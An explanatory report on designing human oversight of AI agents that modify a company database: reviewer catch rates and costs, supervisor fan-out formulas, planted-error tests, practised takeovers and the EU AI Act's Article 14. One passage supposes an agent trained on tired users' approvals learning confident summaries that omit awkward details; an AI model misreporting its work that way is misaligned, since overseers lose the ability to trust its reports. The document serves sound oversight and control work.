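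Whether to add a human reviewer to the automatic checks depends on how much the reviewer catches that the checker misses, and on how much a mistake would cost. If the reviewer makes mistakes similar to the checker's, adding one is worthwhile only when an irreversible mistake costs more than about $150,000. This overlap is a realistic concern, because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the checker had allowed.

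Making actions reversible can save more than adding a reviewer. Suppose the company hides deleted records for 30 days before erasing them and takes similar steps elsewhere, so that 150 of the 200 irreversible actions become reversible. With automatic checks alone, the cost falls from $3,200 to about $1,700, not counting storage. Adding the administrator instead would lower it to $2,600 at best.

With automatic checks alone and 200 irreversible steps a month, the chance of at least one uncaught irreversible mistake in a year is about 38%. A company that could not survive such a loss should not accept that chance, even if the average cost is low. Making 150 of those monthly steps reversible cuts the chance to about 11%.

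The formula also treats d as fixed, although people tend to catch less when they have more to review. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate L, because a leaked address can hurt the customer more than the company.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is robotics researchers' term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood (2004) estimate it in *Fan-out* by dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends on that robot. If a database agent works for 30 minutes after each instruction and then needs 5 minutes of the administrator's time, the estimate is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 agents.

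Olsen and Wood tested this by having people guide simulated robots through mazes. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. In mazes with many obstacles, people kept an average of 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots active. Fan-out depends on the difficulty of the work as well as the robot, so a figure measured on address corrections will not apply to a major reorganisation of the database.

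The estimate is optimistic if agents have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use a formula that includes waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long the person can safely ignore a vehicle, and the 1 counts the vehicle she is attending to. For the database agent, the formula gives 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 if there is no waiting. If each agent also waits 10 minutes on average because she is busy or has not noticed its problem, the formula gives 30 ÷ 15 + 1 = 3.

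In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of computer support. Including waiting time in the estimate of fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, cut it by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed that a drone needed them. People whose version recommended schedule changes to relieve busy periods became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so this could be chance, but it is a reason to test a supervisor's dashboard before adding advice to it.

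Both formulas assume that the agents are alike and work independently. Agents that change the same database may not, because one agent's mistaken merge can give several others bad data, and they may all then need help at once. The formulas also give an upper limit rather than a recommended workload. Seven agents would keep the administrator busy every minute, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit her to four agents even without any waiting.

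Fan-out is most useful for an on-call design, in which the agents do not need watching between requests. If the supervisor has to watch an agent continuously, its neglect time is zero and the formula gives one agent. Fan-out also does not account for mistakes that neither the supervisor nor the agents notice.

### Keeping the supervisor engaged

One way to keep a supervisor engaged is to return part of the work to her from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel themselves while an automated system handled the engine task. During the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the system's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes, and afterwards they detected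 significantly more failures.

Everyone in one group took the task back, while in another group only the people who had been monitoring poorly did. Both arrangements helped. But the experiment tested the benefit only over its remaining 40 minutes, so it doesn't show whether an hour of manual work each month would help someone who supervises an agent all year.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies as evidence that changing how much the machine does according to the situation can improve performance and awareness, reduce workload or maintain skills. It is hard to decide when to hand work back, though. Cummings and colleagues warn that a fixed rule may respond badly to unexpected events and ignores differences between people. The timing matters less for the database than for an aircraft, because the administrator can merge duplicates by hand when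 there is time.

The system can also ask for the administrator's judgement before showing her the agent's, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to prevent anchoring. She might look at 20 pairs of customers and mark which are duplicates before seeing the agent's answers. If she and the agent disagree about three pairs, she has good reason to examine the rest before approving the merge. Doing this for every pair would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so it suits samples and important decisions. She may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

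The company can also rotate people between supervising the agent and other work, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. Rotation should reduce fatigue and help people keep their skills, but each new supervisor has to learn what the agent has been doing, so it is better to change supervisors between the agent's tasks than halfway through one.

Mitchell and colleagues include these ideas in a longer list of proposals. The table shows how one proposal from each of their six categories would apply to the database, with a likely difficulty for each.

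| Category | Proposal applied to the database | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask the administrator which assumption her approval rests on | She may give the same answer every time |
| Decision design | Show a batch of merges as one before-and-after comparison | One bad merge may be hard to see among 200 good ones |
| Behavioural monitoring | Flag approvals that stay fast as the changes become more complex | Experience also makes people faster |
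| Training and exercises | Teach her to tell a fluent explanation from a correct one | The agent's typical mistakes may change with the next model |
| Workload and scheduling | Require breaks during long sessions | The agent must wait, or someone else must take over |
| Role design | Do not let the person who needs a job finished quickly approve it | A small company may have nobody else |

The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people supervising agents. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. If it rewards long review times, for example, the administrator can leave a request open while doing something else.

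They also describe how poor oversight might make an agent worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details. The administrator would then find it even harder to notice a problem. The argument is plausible, though the effect has not been measured, and it suggests that developers should not treat every approval as evidence that the agent did well.

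### Testing the design before relying on it

The company can measure d by planting known mistakes in requests and counting how many the administrator catches. Software should intercept these requests so that nothing harmful runs if she approves them. The mistakes should resemble real ones, including some that look harmless, such as merging the records of a father and son. The company also has to count the legitimate requests she refuses, because refusing everything would also catch every planted mistake.

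Planted errors need to be rare so that they don't make a supervisor more alert than usual, but this makes the test slow. If she reviews 300 requests a month and one in 100 contains a planted error, it takes nearly seven months to collect 20 errors. If she catches 15 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. Combining results from several supervisors gives a more precise estimate of the design's overall catch rate, but not of each person's.

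Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or more training. This seems wiser than punishing people, who would then have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. They also suggest planted tasks for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. An honest agent should report that the file is missing.

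During a practice job, the company can test the administrator's situation awareness with SAGAT, Endsley's method of pausing a task to ask the operator questions. The company might ask which records the agent is changing, why the agent classified them as duplicates, what it will do next and how much time remains to undo the work.

These questions can show why she misses planted errors. If she doesn't know which records the agent is changing, a clearer display may help. If she knows which records but can't explain why the agent chose them, the request should show its reasons. Cummings and colleagues note a concern that people may behave differently when they expect questions, so it makes sense to ask the questions and run the planted-error test in separate sessions.

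In a practised takeover, a tester stops the agent partway through a job on a copy of the database and asks the administrator to make the database safe. For example, the agent may have moved half the customers to a new table while new orders are arriving for both halves. The tester measures how long she takes and checks whether any orders are missing afterwards. The veto condition should use her slower times, because she may be just as slow in a real failure.

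The exercise also tests whether stopping the agent is safe. Stopping a job when half the customers are in each table may cause more harm than letting it finish. The agent could instead work in small steps and finish or reverse the current one before it halts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, and a company can fail at one while achieving the other.

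If the results are good, the company can give the agent more authority in stages. The agent might first only recommend merges, then carry them out with approval, and finally carry them out without it. Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence of limited authority, failure detection, safe recovery and workable human control, among other things. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a certified standard. The company should repeat the tests after a major change to the agent, because people may have learned to look for mistakes that it no longer makes.

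### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that only maintains customer records would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants in the same database could. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both.

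The system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so both in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs can comply. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include many of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

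A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. If both compare the same blurred photograph after seeing the system's answer, they may make the same mistake. Recording each person's judgement before showing it to the other would at least make the two checks more independent.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that other EU laws regulate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance.

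Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to relying on rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot perform the required oversight, so requiring it can legitimise a faulty system. The supervisor's presence reassures the public and lets the agency or vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

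Article 14 partly addresses this objection, since it requires effective oversight, not just a signature, and refers to automation bias. But making overseers aware of a bias does not remove it. The article also sets no minimum catch rate and does not explicitly require anyone to measure one. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still have supervisors who miss 95% of harmful actions. A planted-error test would reveal this before deployment, and the company would then have to find another safeguard or not allow the system to take those actions.
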